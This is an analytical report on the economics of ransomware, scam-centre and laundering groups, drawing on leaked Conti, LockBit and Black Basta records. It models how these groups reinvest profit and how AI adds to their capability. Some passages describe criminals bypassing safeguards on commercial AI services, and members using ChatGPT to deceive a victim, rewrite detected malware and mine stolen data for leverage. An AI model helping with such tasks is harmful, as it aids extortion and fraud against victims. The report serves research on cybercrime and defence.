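# Profit reinvestment and capability growth in criminal groups that use AI

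## How these groups earn money, and what a reinvestment loop would be

Criminal groups that steal or extort money online have costs, suppliers and profits, as legal firms do. Many now use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly generative tools that produce text, code or speech. A group is in a reinvestment loop when it spends profit on capability that brings in more profit, which it spends the same way. Capability means what a group can do with its people, tools, access and infrastructure. If such loops are common and AI makes each cycle cheaper, the richest groups should improve faster than the police and the companies that defend against them. Criminal capability grows for other reasons if these loops are rare, and different measures would slow it.

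In a press release of April 2025, which Scoop ran as *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals*, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) asserted that many South-East Asian scam groups had reached "industrial proportions by reinvesting their profits" and by using a workforce of hundreds of thousands, many of them victims of trafficking. *Money for Crime and Money from Crime*, by the criminologist Levi (2015), reports an older argument from the economist Peter Reuter that an illegal business has to grow largely out of its own profit because it is a bad risk for lenders. The business is hardly separable from its owner, so a lender loses everything if the owner dies or goes to prison. It also keeps few records that a lender could check, and no court will enforce the debt. Levi adds that European research did find outside finance, such as credit from suppliers and advances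 from customers, and that connections were scarcer than finance. Reuter's argument explains why a group that wants to grow would need to reinvest, but not how many groups want to grow.

### Ransomware, fraud and laundering

Ransomware is extortion by locking a victim's files, stealing them and threatening to publish, or both. Much of the trade runs as ransomware-as-a-service, in which a core group supplies the software and partners called affiliates carry out the attacks for a share of the ransom. The core group's platform can also include a leak site for publishing stolen data, negotiators and a laundering service, according to *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the yearly cybercrime review by Europol, the EU police agency. Leak sites take a lot of resources to run, which is one reason attackers rent a platform instead of building one. Affiliates can break into a company themselves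 or buy access from initial access brokers, criminals who break into networks and sell the way in. According to figures from the security firm Mandiant, 30% of intrusions started from an earlier compromise, up from 15% a year before. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, cites these figures and attributes the rise to access brokers.

The victim pays in cryptocurrency, and the core group and the affiliate divide the money. *Ransomware*, a survey article in *Communications of the ACM*, puts the affiliate's usual share at about 70%. Europol reports that Qilin, a dominant ransomware family in 2025, offers affiliates 80% to 85%. Its core group therefore keeps $150,000 to $200,000 of a $1 million ransom and has to pay for programmers and servers from that. Brokers receive little of the money. The Record reports that the blockchain-analysis firm Chainalysis traced about $14 million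 in payments to them in 2025. Some groups work without partners. Cl0p, for example, develops its own malware, carries out its own attacks and is known for exploiting zero-days, software flaws that attackers can use before the maker has issued a fix.

AI can help with phishing messages, code and negotiation, but its most interesting use may be searching the stolen data. Groups copy whole databases but lack the staff, and often the English, to find what would hurt the victim most. RUSI's *Beyond the Hype*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence think tank, describes a group called FulcrumSec that used a language model to search stolen data for leverage during a negotiation. In August 2025 the ransomware group DragonForce began offering its affiliates analysis of stolen data, with call scripts and draft letters, for a fee that Europol says can exceed 20% of the ransom.

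Organised online fraud differs in that victims send the money willingly, at least at first. *Deepfakes, voice cloning and weaponised AI* (Gil, 2026) begins with the Sawyers, Australians nearing retirement who wanted a low-risk investment for their pension and clicked on something online that looked legitimate. Such a click may lead to a scam centre, where workers, many of them captive, talk to victims from scripts. The centre pays marketers to place false advertisements and buys stolen data, false accounts and phone numbers from other specialists. The sale of such tools, data, identities and labour is called fraud-as-a-service. According to Europol, one supplier, a ring of seven Latvians whom police arrested in October 2025, ran 1,200 devices holding 40,000 SIM cards, which its customers used to open more than 49 million online accounts. *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected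 Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) quotes UNODC's regional representative, who compared the whole arrangement to "corporate franchising". Fraud groups use AI in their conversations with victims. Europol describes voice bots that screen victims in bulk, so that call-centre staff take over only with the promising ones, and models that write scripts for the staff.

Cryptocurrency laundering serves the other two trades. The launderer takes in money that is visibly linked to crime, returns money that is harder to trace, and keeps a fee. A mixer pools many customers' coins and pays out different ones. A bridge moves value from one blockchain to another, where anyone tracing it has to find it again. Someone then has to turn the coins into spendable cash through a lax exchange, a prepaid card or a physical cash desk. Cryptomixer had mixed more than €1.3 billion in Bitcoin since 2016 when Swiss and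 German police shut it down in November 2025 and seized more than €25 million in cryptocurrency. INTERPOL (2026) describes fraud networks increasingly working with specialised laundering groups. AI has a less obvious role here, since much of the automation is ordinary software that swaps coins by fixed rules. Launderers are most likely to use AI to pass the identity checks they face repeatedly when opening new accounts at banks and exchanges.

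Suppliers often serve several trades at once. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports Chainalysis's finding that profit-seeking criminals and state-linked spies now rent the same hosting, proxy networks and malware loaders. Adding up the receipts of every criminal business counts one victim's dollar several times, because the money a scam centre takes from victims and spends on SIM cards, for example, is also revenue for the SIM farm.

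### Revenue, attacks and capability

Attacks, criminal revenue and criminal capability can move in opposite directions, though news reports often treat a rise in each as one development. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports, from Chainalysis data, that the number of attacks ransomware groups claimed rose by 50% in 2025, while the money they collected fell by 8%. The median payment rose more than fourfold in the same year, to nearly $60,000. Either the attack count or the median payment, taken alone, would have wrongly suggested that revenue had grown sharply.

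Attack counts are also a poor measure of what any single group can do. Europol counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025, many of them short-lived, with the same administrators and affiliates working under different names. If a large group splits into five small ones, total attacks may rise even as each successor is less capable than the original group. A very successful break-in can also produce more victims than a group can handle. Cl0p used a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit to take data relating to more than a thousand victims at once, and according to RUSI there were signs that the group struggled to manage so many.

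Revenue is no better as a stand-in for capability. It can rise because one victim was rich, or because the total covers many kinds of actors. Chainalysis' *2026 Crypto Crime Report Introduction* (2026) puts the cryptocurrency received by illicit addresses in 2025 at no less than $154 billion, up 162%, but the main cause was a 694% rise in receipts by sanctioned entities, which include states evading sanctions. Revenue also does not increase a group's capability if its owners spend it on cars and flats.

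Spending on the business can also leave a group's capability unchanged or reduced. Some of it covers running costs, as when an affiliate buys access to one company and uses it up in a single attack. Some of it only repairs damage. According to JURIST's *UN report exposes explosive growth of Southeast Asian crime syndicates* (2026), an article on a later UNODC report, scam syndicates that the authorities disrupt in one place "immediately reinvest profits to relocate to smaller facilities" in Cambodian towns such as Poipet and Sihanoukville. This is reinvestment, even though the group ends up in smaller premises than before. UNODC's 2025 statement does not separate this kind of spending from spending that adds capability. Telling them apart requires comparing what a group adds with what it loses.

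### An accounting model

The following model does this in one line. It is this report's own illustration, with round numbers that describe no real group:

K(next) = (1 − d)K + e × s × (1 − f) × P + X

K is the group's capability at the start of a period, valued at what it would cost to replace. The loss rate, d, is the share of K that the group loses during the period through arrests, splits, patches or exposure. P is profit after partners' shares and running costs. Laundering fees, freezes and seizures take a fraction f of that profit, leaving the retained share, 1 − f. The reinvestment rate, s, is the fraction of retained profit that the group spends on capability, and its members take the rest. Each dollar of that spending adds e dollars' worth of capability, so e is below 1 for a group that hires badly or overpays. X is outside capability, which a group gets cheaply from AI that others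 paid to develop.

To isolate the loop, set X to zero and suppose that profit is proportional to capability, P = rK, where r is the profit that each dollar of capability earns in a period. Then

K(next) = [1 − d + e × s × (1 − f) × r] × K

and capability grows only if the bracket is larger than 1, which means

e × s × (1 − f) × r > d

The left side is what the group adds in a period as a fraction of what it has, and the right side is the fraction it loses. High profit alone does not satisfy the condition, because r is multiplied by three other terms, and each can be small.

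Suppose a group has $10 million of capability, with e = 1, r = 0.8, f = 0.2 and d = 0.3. It earns $8 million in one period, of which launderers and seizures take $1.6 million, leaving $6.4 million. It also loses $3 million of capability. If it reinvests a tenth of what it retains (s = 0.1), it buys back $640,000 of capability and ends the period with $7.64 million, a fall of 23.6%. After five such periods, about a quarter of the original capability is left. If it reinvests half (s = 0.5), it buys $3.2 million and ends the period with $10.2 million, a gain of 2%. To keep its capability constant, the group has to reinvest about 47% of what it retains.

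*Drug Trafficking, Money Laundering and the Business Cycle* (Barone, Delle Side and Masciandaro, 2017) uses a similar model. It treats illegal capital as a stock that grows when criminals put part of their earnings back into illegal markets, and it includes a cost on the part they launder. In an earlier version by two of the three, the stock grew exponentially. The 2017 paper uses a logistic curve instead, so growth slows as capital nears a ceiling, partly on the expectation that the chance of discovery and conviction rises with the amount of illegal capital. In the terms used here, d would rise with K. The paper fits its model to estimates for the world drug trade from 1998 to 2008, so it lends the general shape some support but gives no values for online crime.

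The terms also affect one another. Levi points out that if controls on laundering keep criminal money out of the legal economy, they push groups towards reinvesting it in crime. Stricter controls would then raise f, which slows the loop, and raise s, which speeds it up. If f in the example rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and the group reinvests two thirds instead of half because it has fewer places to put the money, the two changes cancel exactly and the group still grows by 2%.

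### Why the return may fall

Holding r constant favors growth more than any other assumption in the example. At s = 0.5, a drop in r from 0.8 to 0.75 is enough to stop growth, and there are good reasons to expect a drop at least that large.

As victims adapted, the payment rate (the share of extortion victims who pay) fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 28.8% in 2025, according to Chainalysis figures reported by Computing. Sources count victims differently, so the decline is more certain than the exact rates. Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags (2017) anticipated part of this adaptation in *On the Economics of Ransomware*. They built what they believed to be the first game-theoretic model of ransomware and examined how far backups could deter attackers if whole industries invested in them. Companies have since become better at surviving the loss of their files, and Europol describes extortionists turning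 to threats to publish stolen data, which backups can't prevent.

Better defences also lower r. In *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), an attack pays only if its benefit, multiplied by the chance that the defender fails to block it, exceeds its cost. An attack that costs $1,000 and yields $10,000 stops paying once defenders block more than 90% of attempts. Cheap AI could have the opposite effect. If automation cuts the cost to $100, defenders have to block more than 99%. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the general argument that as the cost of running models falls, attacks that seldom succeed become worth attempting in bulk.

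Rivals also copy each other's tools. DragonForce builds its software from leaked Conti and LockBit code, and LockBit sells access to its latest version for about $500, according to Europol. When tools are this easy to get, core groups have to compete for affiliates, and the 80% to 85% share of ransoms that Qilin gives its affiliates looks like the result. A core group that pays affiliates 85% instead of 70% keeps half as much of each ransom, even though its capabilities are the same.

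Groups can also run out of useful things to buy. RUSI argues that most groups already have access to enough victims, that they copy others more than they innovate, and that they change their methods mainly when the old ones stop making money. If so, a group that doubled its spending on break-ins would fall well short of doubling its profit. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, similarly found almost no discussion of using AI coding assistants or agents to scale up ransomware, botnets or most other established forms of cybercrime. It also found signs that adoption was levelling off. Forum posts are imperfect evidence because closed groups have little reason to post there, but they do cover low- and mid-level criminals.

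INTERPOL, however, estimates that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods. If r in the example rose by that factor and nothing else changed, the break-even reinvestment rate would fall from 47% to about 10%, and a group could spend nearly all its profit on its members and still roughly maintain its capability. But INTERPOL's figure compares profit per scam, while r is profit per dollar of capability. The figure also compares users of AI with non-users, so some of the advantage should disappear once rivals adopt the same tools and compete for the same victims.

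### Growth that others paid for

The last term, X, needs separate treatment because it can produce growth without any reinvestment loop. AI companies spend very large sums on models for their own reasons, and criminals then use the results. Some use ordinary commercial services, often by bypassing the safeguards. Others download open-weight models, which anyone can run and whose developers cannot cut off users. The group's gain is the amount it would otherwise have had to spend to get the same work done. Any subscription fee counts as a running cost.

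Compare two groups, each with $10 million of capability and the same e, r, f and d as before. One reinvests half of its retained profit and gets nothing from outside. The other reinvests a tenth, and receives $2.56 million of outside capability in the first period and 2% more in each period after that, as the available models improve. Both grow by exactly 2% a period for as long as this continues. An observer who could measure their capability perfectly, and nothing else, would never be able to tell which was which. They would respond quite differently to pressure, as the model's results for the next period show:

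| Change | Group growing from profit | Group growing from outside capability |
|---|---|---|
| No change | +2% | +2% |
| Laundering and seizure take 50% of profit instead of 20% | −10% | −0.4% |
| Profit per dollar of capability halves | −14% | −1.2% |
| Outside capability stops | +2% | −23.6% |
| Loss rate rises from 0.3 to 0.4 | −8% | −8% |

Seizing money hurts the first group badly but has little effect on the second, while arrests and takedowns hurt both equally. The second group's growth depends on the progress of AI developers and on the adoption lag (the time between a capability appearing in the best models and a given group using it in practice), and only slightly on its own success. Its poorer rivals can have the same models, so its wealth does not put it further ahead of them. The second group can still do harm, and if models improve quickly, its capability may rise faster than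 any reinvestment loop could drive it.

The division is less clear where AI changes the other terms. A coding assistant that lets one programmer do the work of two raises e, and a voice bot that finds willing victims faster raises r. Either change could push a group over the threshold. In the example, a group that reinvests 30% of its retained profit is shrinking by about 11% a period, but it would begin to grow if AI raised e from 1 to 1.6. Its growth would then compound from profit, though outside AI would be the cause. Telling whether this has happened requires evidence of what groups do with their money, which victim counts and payment totals don't provide.

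## What leaked records show about how ransomware groups spend

The best evidence of what ransomware groups do with their money comes from their leaked internal records. A Ukrainian researcher published the internal chats of one large group, Conti, in 2022. In 2025 an anonymous leaker released Black Basta's chats, and a hacker copied and released LockBit's management database. The files include wage requests, rental prices and arguments about whether to buy things. An economic theory of such businesses, developed long before these leaks, predicts that they will grow little.

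### Why illegal firms should stay small

Peter Reuter, whose argument about lenders appears in the previous section, set out the theory in *Disorganized Crime* (1983), a study of illegal bookmaking, numbers lotteries and loansharking in New York. An illegal business cannot take a cheating partner to court, and the police may seize its assets or arrest its people at any time. Every employee knows something that could send the owner to prison, so owners hire few people and tell them little. Because owners also lack outside capital, their businesses should be small and seldom outlast them. The same reasoning suggests a low reinvestment rate, since an owner has little reason to build up an asset that nobody can legally buy and the police can seize.

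Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio, researchers at Microsoft, described a further problem in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009). They looked at chat channels where people offered stolen card numbers and bank logins for a small fraction of their face value, and asked why anyone who could empty an account would sell it so cheaply. They concluded that many sellers were cheats, known as rippers, who took the money and delivered nothing of value. Buyers could not tell good offers from bad ones, so they paid little, which drove away anyone with something good to sell. Herley and Florêncio called this loss the ripper tax, and argued that capable criminals avoid it by working in stable gangs and leaving the open market to people without connections. For a group with profit to spend, the ripper tax lowers *e*, the capability that each dollar buys. The tax should be highest for goods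 that a buyer cannot inspect before paying, such as a secret software flaw.

### Conti as an employer

Conti seems at first to contradict Reuter. It emerged in 2020 and had at least 700 victims by early 2022, most of them large companies. Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech* (2022) describes offices, recruiters, performance reviews and a referral bonus. Managers also used fines imposed on other staff to fund an employee-of-the-month award worth half the winner's salary.

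However, the records also show the costs that Reuter predicted. Recruiters removed names from CVs before passing them to the hiring manager. Some programmers did not know they worked for criminals. One had apparently written the server software for Trickbot, the malware that often gave Conti its first foothold in a victim's network, and a colleague told him it was for analysing advertisements. When such programmers worked out the truth, Conti offered them a raise. Conti also needed security products to test its malware against, but security companies would not knowingly sell to it, so in at least one case it bought the software through a middleman, who charged a large premium. Conti grew large in spite of the law, but it paid more than a legal firm would for the same staff and tools.

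### Conti's accounts

In *Money Over Morals*, Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) used the leak to reconstruct Conti's income and expenses. They searched 168,624 messages from the group's main chat server, sent under 463 usernames between June 2020 and February 2022, and found 665 Bitcoin addresses. They found one more in a second chat system. To find out what each address was for, they read the ten messages before and after it. They labelled an address as salary if a worker gave it when asking for wages, as reimbursement if a worker gave it when asking to be repaid for a tool or service, and as ransom if it received money from a victim. Three of the researchers divided up the addresses, and one person labelled each. To check their consistency, all three independently labelled the same 100 posts, and their agreement scored 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

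Only five ransom addresses turned up this way, because Conti mostly dealt with victims through a separate portal. To find others, Gray and colleagues used a payment pattern they had noticed in 17 of 32 ransom addresses already known to be Conti's. Each of the 17 had sent its money directly to two wallets in an exact proportion, most often 20% to the core group and 80% to the affiliate. The researchers searched for other addresses that had split their money by an exact multiple of 5%. An address also had to have sent some money, directly or through other addresses, to an address in the leak, and to have received more than 99% of its money from a low-risk exchange or from one large cluster of addresses whose owner they could not identify.

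Seventy-five addresses passed, with $83.9 million in likely ransoms. Gray and colleagues assigned $57.4 million of it to Conti and $26.5 million to Ryuk, the ransomware that the same people ran before March 2020. The total could be too low or too high. Almost half of the known addresses showed no split, so the method probably misses many ransoms. But $64.8 million of the total came from the unidentified cluster, which the researchers suspect belongs to a trading desk used by a firm that negotiates for victims. If they are wrong, much of the total would have to be removed.

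The Ryuk money is the clearest sign of reinvestment in the three leaks. Some of what the group earned as Ryuk ended up in the addresses from which Conti's staff drew wages and expenses, so past ransoms helped pay for a new business. The records do not show how much of the $26.5 million reached those addresses.

With the payments that were already public, Gray and colleagues counted $77.9 million in ransoms for Conti, against $31.2 million in expenses. Salary addresses received $21.9 million and reimbursement addresses $3.8 million, while another $5.4 million went to addresses that served both purposes. What share of income this represents depends heavily on what one takes the income to be:

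| Income taken as the base | Wages | Reimbursed tools and services | All recorded expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $77.9 million, the ransoms that Gray and colleagues traced | 28–35% | 5–12% | 40% |
| $180 million, Chainalysis's estimate for 2021 alone | 12–15% | 2–5% | 17% |
| $36 million, a 20% share of that estimate | 61–76% | 11–26% | 87% |

The ranges allow for the mixed addresses, which could belong in either column. The percentages in the last two rows are too high because they divide about twenty months of expenses by one year of income. The bottom row still uses the income figure closest to Conti's revenue in the accounting sense, because the affiliates' 80% did not belong to the core group.

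The top row cannot fully account for Conti's income, because a fifth of $77.9 million is $15.6 million, which would have covered only half of the recorded expenses. Conti must have collected ransoms that nobody has traced or kept much more than a fifth of some ransoms, and it probably did both. It employed its own hackers as well as working with affiliates, and it would not have needed to split the ransoms its own hackers earned.

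The payments labeled "wages" also seem to include more than salaries. The addresses that a manager called Tramp claimed to own received $1.2 million, which looks more like a share of the profit than a salary. Another manager, Mango, sent the group's leader a monthly budget of $146,294 for 81 people, or about $1,800 each.

That budget is the closest the leak comes to a figure for development spending. Mango's main team of 52 cost $97,447 a month. Sixteen reverse engineers, who take other people's software apart to learn how it works, cost $23,347, and a research team of six cost $12,500. The rest went on four people who gathered public information, such as a victim's revenue, and on a small new team. Research and reverse engineering therefore took about a quarter of the budget. Some of this work was closer to copying than to invention. Check Point Research found that the reverse engineers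 had studied the rival Maze ransomware to help build Conti's own. The main team must have written some new software as well, but the budget doesn't show how much, because a programmer's salary covered both building new tools and fixing old ones.

### LockBit's unspent commissions

LockBit's database covers December 2024 to April 2025, when the group was trying to recover from a police operation. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) checked the Bitcoin addresses in the database against public transaction records up to the end of May 2025.

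Newcomers could join LockBit's junior affiliate programme for $777. The group generated 2,338 Bitcoin addresses to receive the fee, but only twelve received money, a total of about $9,300 if each applicant paid once. There may have been more recruits, because the database lists 62 users tagged as newbies and the programme also accepted Monero, a cryptocurrency that is much harder to trace. Still, fees at this level would hardly pay for one experienced programmer. The price also seems to have fallen since, as Europol more recently reported a fee of about $500 for access to LockBit's software.

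LockBit also received few ransoms. The database held 59,975 addresses for the group's own income, but only 19 had received anything, about 5 bitcoin in all, or roughly $520,000 at the price the study uses. In the negotiation chats, Castaño and colleagues found 25 addresses that LockBit had given to victims, 19 of which had received a total of about 6.8 bitcoin. In most cases, LockBit moved 19% to 20% of the ransom to one of its own addresses. It often did this almost as soon as the victim had paid, which makes sense because it cannot sue an affiliate who keeps the whole ransom.

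Income was also uneven. Sixteen of the 19 addresses held commissions from ransoms in the chats, totaling only 0.67 bitcoin, or about $70,000. The other three held about 4.3 bitcoin, 87% of the total, and Castaño and colleagues could not match them to any victim. The study's counts of payment patterns do not quite add up, so these shares are approximate, but a few large payments clearly made up most of the income. A group with such uneven income would find it hard to plan its spending the way a firm with steady sales does.

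Castaño and colleagues presume that LockBit kept its one-fifth commission "as a profit and to finance further operations". The transactions are better evidence of profit than of reinvestment, because most of the addresses that received the commissions had not sent the money anywhere by the end of May. The group may have spent it later. It could have used some of the money to improve its security, since its panel stored users' passwords in plain text and a hacker stole all of them.

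### Black Basta between renting and building

The Black Basta chats are the most useful of the three for seeing how a group decides what to pay for. They contain about 200,000 messages from September 2023 to September 2024, by which time the group had reportedly extorted more than $100 million. Its leader, who wrote as gg, was Tramp from Conti, according to *Analysis of Black Basta Ransomware Chat Leaks* by Trellix, a security company that had also studied the Conti chats.

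The group rented much of what it used. It paid about $4,000 a month for IcedID, a loader, which is a program that gets into a computer and then installs other malware. Another supplier, Rastafareye, asked $15,000 for a tool and gave regular customers 10% off. *Behind Black Basta* (Yoshikawa, Kasuya and colleagues, 2025), a Japanese security company's study of the chats, translates the group's later dispute with Rastafareye. In September 2023 gg complained that Rastafareye was certainly stealing infected machines from the people who rented the loader. A few weeks later Rastafareye announced a move to private clients and asked for $1 million for a year of exclusive use, calling this a worthy amount for a group with Black Basta's reputation. The group called the demand rude and offered a few months' rent in advance.

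The seller who rented out a tool and robbed the customer is the kind of cheat Herley and Florêncio described. The seller also set the price according to the buyer's reputation for being rich. If other suppliers do the same, successful groups get less capability per dollar than poor ones, and part of their profit goes to their suppliers.

Black Basta also built its own tools, but slowly. After police took down Qakbot, the loader it had relied on, a replacement called Pikabot took a year. gg blamed the delay on a programmer less able than Qakbot's. Breaker, a program for controlling computers inside a victim's network, had been in development for two years. It was meant to end the group's reliance on the standard tools that everyone else also used. Neither project seems to have been short of money.

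The group's most ambitious project needed little money upfront. In May 2024, after an attack on the American hospital network Ascension drew unwanted attention, gg decided to write new ransomware under a new name. Pikabot's programmer would build it for 5% of future ransoms and a $100,000 bonus from the first victim. The existing ransomware's programmer already received 10% of ransoms. Because developers on such terms are paid from what their work earns, a new group with no profit to reinvest could offer the same deal, provided that a good programmer believed in it. Here, gg's reputation and contacts probably mattered more than savings.

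Distrust still limited what the group could build. gg wanted nobody but the new programmer to know about the project, not even the person who had written Black Basta's existing ransomware. In the same conversation, gg said that people asked for the group's software every day now that nobody trusted LockBit. By gg's account, the group always refused these requests, whereas a legal software company would normally accept them.

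### Everyday use of ChatGPT

In the chats, members use AI as an ordinary office tool. Trellix found that gg bought ChatGPT accounts on an online marketplace and shared the passwords with colleagues. When one member logged into a victim's computer while the owner was using it, the alarmed owner opened a chat window. The member had ChatGPT write a convincing note about a routine technical inspection, sent it, and reported that the victim calmed down. The Pikabot programmer asked ChatGPT why a program would not run on a different kind of processor. After antivirus products began detecting a piece of malware, gg told another programmer to use ChatGPT to rewrite it in a different programming language. A negotiator who collected contact details at target companies said that OpenAI's programming interface was automating the work.

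The group paid only for the accounts, so nobody had to argue over a budget. In the model's terms, this is outside capability. The help was also modest, since rewriting detected malware restores something the group already had, and the note saved one attack. The chats end in September 2024, when the available models were much weaker than today's, so they are a poor guide to what a similar group could get from AI now, but better evidence of how readily it would try.

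### Did Black Basta buy zero-days?

In June 2025 the security company Rapid7 drew a much stronger conclusion from the same chats. Its *2025 Ransomware* (2025) states that ransomware groups "are reinvesting the ransoms they're paid to purchase zero days", and that the chats verified a trend Rapid7 had long suspected. LevelBlue, another security company, also describes Black Basta as acquiring zero-days. If buying zero-days with ransom money were common, it would be close to a textbook example of a reinvestment loop.

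In Rapid7's main example, someone offered Black Basta a zero-day in Ivanti Connect Secure, a product that companies use for remote access, for $200,000 on 23 November 2023. Rapid7 says it is unclear whether the group bought it. The second example is an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw, for Juniper firewalls. Rapid7 says Black Basta did buy this one, but it gives no price and does not call the exploit a zero-day.

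The messages that Yoshikawa and colleagues translate come from an earlier stage of such deals. On 10 November 2023, gg reported that a seller had a Juniper zero-day and proposed scanning the internet to see how many of the devices were exposed. A careful investor would do the same, since an exploit is worth little if few potential victims use the product. On 29 November, gg asked a colleague whether to get another exploit. The colleague asked if gg would buy it right away, and gg answered that a description would do for now. None of the exchanges in Yoshikawa and colleagues' section on purchases includes a payment.

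Two other details make purchases more plausible. On the same day in November, gg mentioned that a Windows zero-day was available that would give an intruder greater control of a machine. Between December 2023 and February 2024, Black Basta exploited a Windows flaw of the same kind, which Microsoft did not fix until March. The group therefore had at least one working zero-day soon after discussing one, but no message connects the two, and its own programmers could have found the flaw. In April 2024, a member asked whether an exploit for a newly announced flaw had been bought, and gg replied that it was public and came from a forum. The question suggests that the group sometimes bought exploits.

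The chats contain several offers, some careful appraisal, and, according to Rapid7, one completed purchase at an unknown price. They show that Black Basta was looking to buy exploits, but they do not support a general claim about ransomware groups. The $200,000 figure comes from a deal that may never have happened.

Garrity, in *Exposing CVEs from Black Bastas' Chats*, found that the group's members considered buying exploits only "with hesitancy". Price is unlikely to have been the obstacle. The Ivanti offer was expensive compared with the prices listed in TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*, which are $75,000 for a Juniper exploit and $100,000 for several comparable products, but the group could have afforded it, since it came to 0.2% of what the group is said to have extorted over its life. The ripper tax is one likely reason for the hesitancy. A seller who reveals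 enough to prove that a flaw is real has given away much of what is for sale, so the buyer has to pay largely on trust.

The group also had free alternatives to secret exploits. Garrity counted 62 publicly catalogued flaws in the chats, 53 of them already known to have been exploited by attackers, and concluded that the group preferred flaws for which exploits were available. Members also picked up new flaws quickly. Yoshikawa and colleagues found that the chats mentioned 27 flaws that became public during the period, and that members were discussing 14 of them within a week. As long as many companies take longer than a week to install a fix, a group can break into them without buying secret exploits.

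### Maintenance and new capability

Running costs, repairs and additions to capability all appear in these leaks. The clearest cases divide as follows:

| Spending | Cost in the records | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Conti's testers and crypters, who keep malware from being detected | Part of the payroll | Running cost |
| Black Basta's rented IcedID loader | About $4,000 a month | Running cost |
| Black Basta's new SIM cards and servers after the Ascension attack | Not recorded | Repair |
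| Pikabot, after the loss of Qakbot | A year of work | Repair |
| New ransomware to replace Black Basta's | 5% of ransoms, and $100,000 from the first | Mostly repair |
| Conti's research and reverse-engineering teams | $35,847 a month | Mostly new capability |
| Breaker | Two years of work | New capability |
| Ivanti zero-day | $200,000 asked | New capability until a fix, if bought |

Most of the items are running costs or repairs. The new ransomware, which gg expected the whole world to hear about, was mainly a way to stop using a name that had become dangerous. It would have added capability only to the extent that it was faster or harder to disrupt than the old ransomware.

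Conti's reinvestment rate can be roughly estimated by assuming that Mango's proportions held for the whole group. About a quarter of the $31.2 million in expenses, or $7.6 million, would then have gone to capability, and the other $23.6 million to running costs. If Conti kept all of the $77.9 million in traced ransoms, it had $54.3 million left after running costs and reinvested 14% of it. If it received only the $36 million in the bottom row of the earlier table, it had $12.4 million left and reinvested 61%. Both rates ignore the cost of laundering. The group in the previous section's example, which used invented numbers, needed to reinvest 47% to avoid declining, so a range from 14% to 61% could mean either rapid decline or healthy growth. Better accounts, especially a record of what the leaders took for themselves, would narrow the range.

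The leak of February 2025 made Breaker's manual public, along with much about Black Basta's servers and methods, and the group had by then stopped naming new victims. The two years of work it had paid for were suddenly worth far less to it. The programmers kept their skills, as Yoshikawa and colleagues point out, and could take them to another group. Across the leaks, relationships last longer than group names, which are short-lived, as Reuter would expect. For example, gg planned to host the new ransomware with a provider that the group had used for fifteen years.

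### Which groups leak

All of this evidence comes from groups whose records leaked, and they are not typical. A group needs to be fairly large before it has a payroll to discuss on a chat server, and each additional member is another person who might leak the discussions. A crew of four friends may keep no financial records at all. Relying on Conti and Black Basta alone would probably make ransomware groups seem more like companies than most of them are.

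The records also tend to come from groups in trouble. Conti's leak followed its public support for the Russian government, but by then its leader had been silent for weeks, there were problems with wages, and staff had been told to take two or three months off. Black Basta's leaker accused it of attacking Russian banks, though Trellix found no evidence that it had. Communications of the ACM notes that Russia tolerates such groups as long as they cause no trouble at home, so an attack on Russian banks would be a serious matter for a gang based in Moscow. Groups under pressure spend on repairs and put off new projects, so their records may understate what a healthy group invests. This bias works in the opposite direction to the bias from size, and nobody knows which is larger.

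The sample also contains fewer independent cases than it seems to. Trellix treats Black Basta as Conti under a new name, and if gg is Tramp, the two sets of chats partly record the habits of one person. Cl0p, the group best known for zero-day campaigns, is not in the sample. It has the most obvious reason to buy an exploit, so Black Basta's hesitation over a $200,000 one is weak evidence about Cl0p.

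## Ransomware revenue and the return on bought capability

The leaked records show what ransomware groups bought, but rarely how much a purchase earned them. The return has probably shrunk since 2023, because ransomware revenue fell and then stayed flat while the number of claimed attacks kept rising.

### Revenue since 2023

Chainalysis estimates that ransomware groups received about $1.23 billion in 2023, $892 million in 2024 and $820 million in 2025. Its *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) reports that the number of victims claimed by the groups rose 50% in 2025. The company identifies cryptocurrency addresses that belong to ransomware groups and adds up what they received. According to the SANS Institute, it learns of the addresses from ransom notes, dark-web posts and firms that help victims. Some of this information arrives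 long after the payment, so first estimates are too low.

Chainalysis first put the 2024 total at $813 million, for example, and has since raised it by almost 10%. The 8% fall reported for 2025 compares a new estimate with one that already includes a year of revisions. First estimates rose by about 1%, from $813 million for 2024 to $820 million for 2025. If the 2025 total is revised upward as much as the 2024 total was, it will reach about $900 million, also 1% more than the year before. Revenue was therefore roughly flat in 2025, about a quarter below its 2023 level.

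The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) compiles a separate series from the suspicious activity reports that banks and other financial firms file. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* puts ransomware payments at about $1.1 billion in 2023 and $734 million in 2024. These totals are unlikely to match Chainalysis's exactly, because FinCEN sees only what financial firms noticed and reported, and it includes attempted payments. But both series show a large fall in 2024, of 33% in FinCEN's data and 27% in Chainalysis's, even though their methods have little in common.

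FinCEN's figures show that the number of incidents fell by only 2%, while the average amount per incident fell from about $730,000 to $500,000. The median payment fell by just 11%, so the fall in total payments must have been mostly in very large ones. FinCEN notes that police had disrupted two leading groups, ALPHV/BlackCat in December 2023 and LockBit in February 2024. BlackCat had brought in about $395 million over the three years from 353 incidents, more than three times what the group Akira made from a similar number. FinCEN's total for Black Basta, about $138 million, is consistent with reports that the group had extorted more than $100 million.

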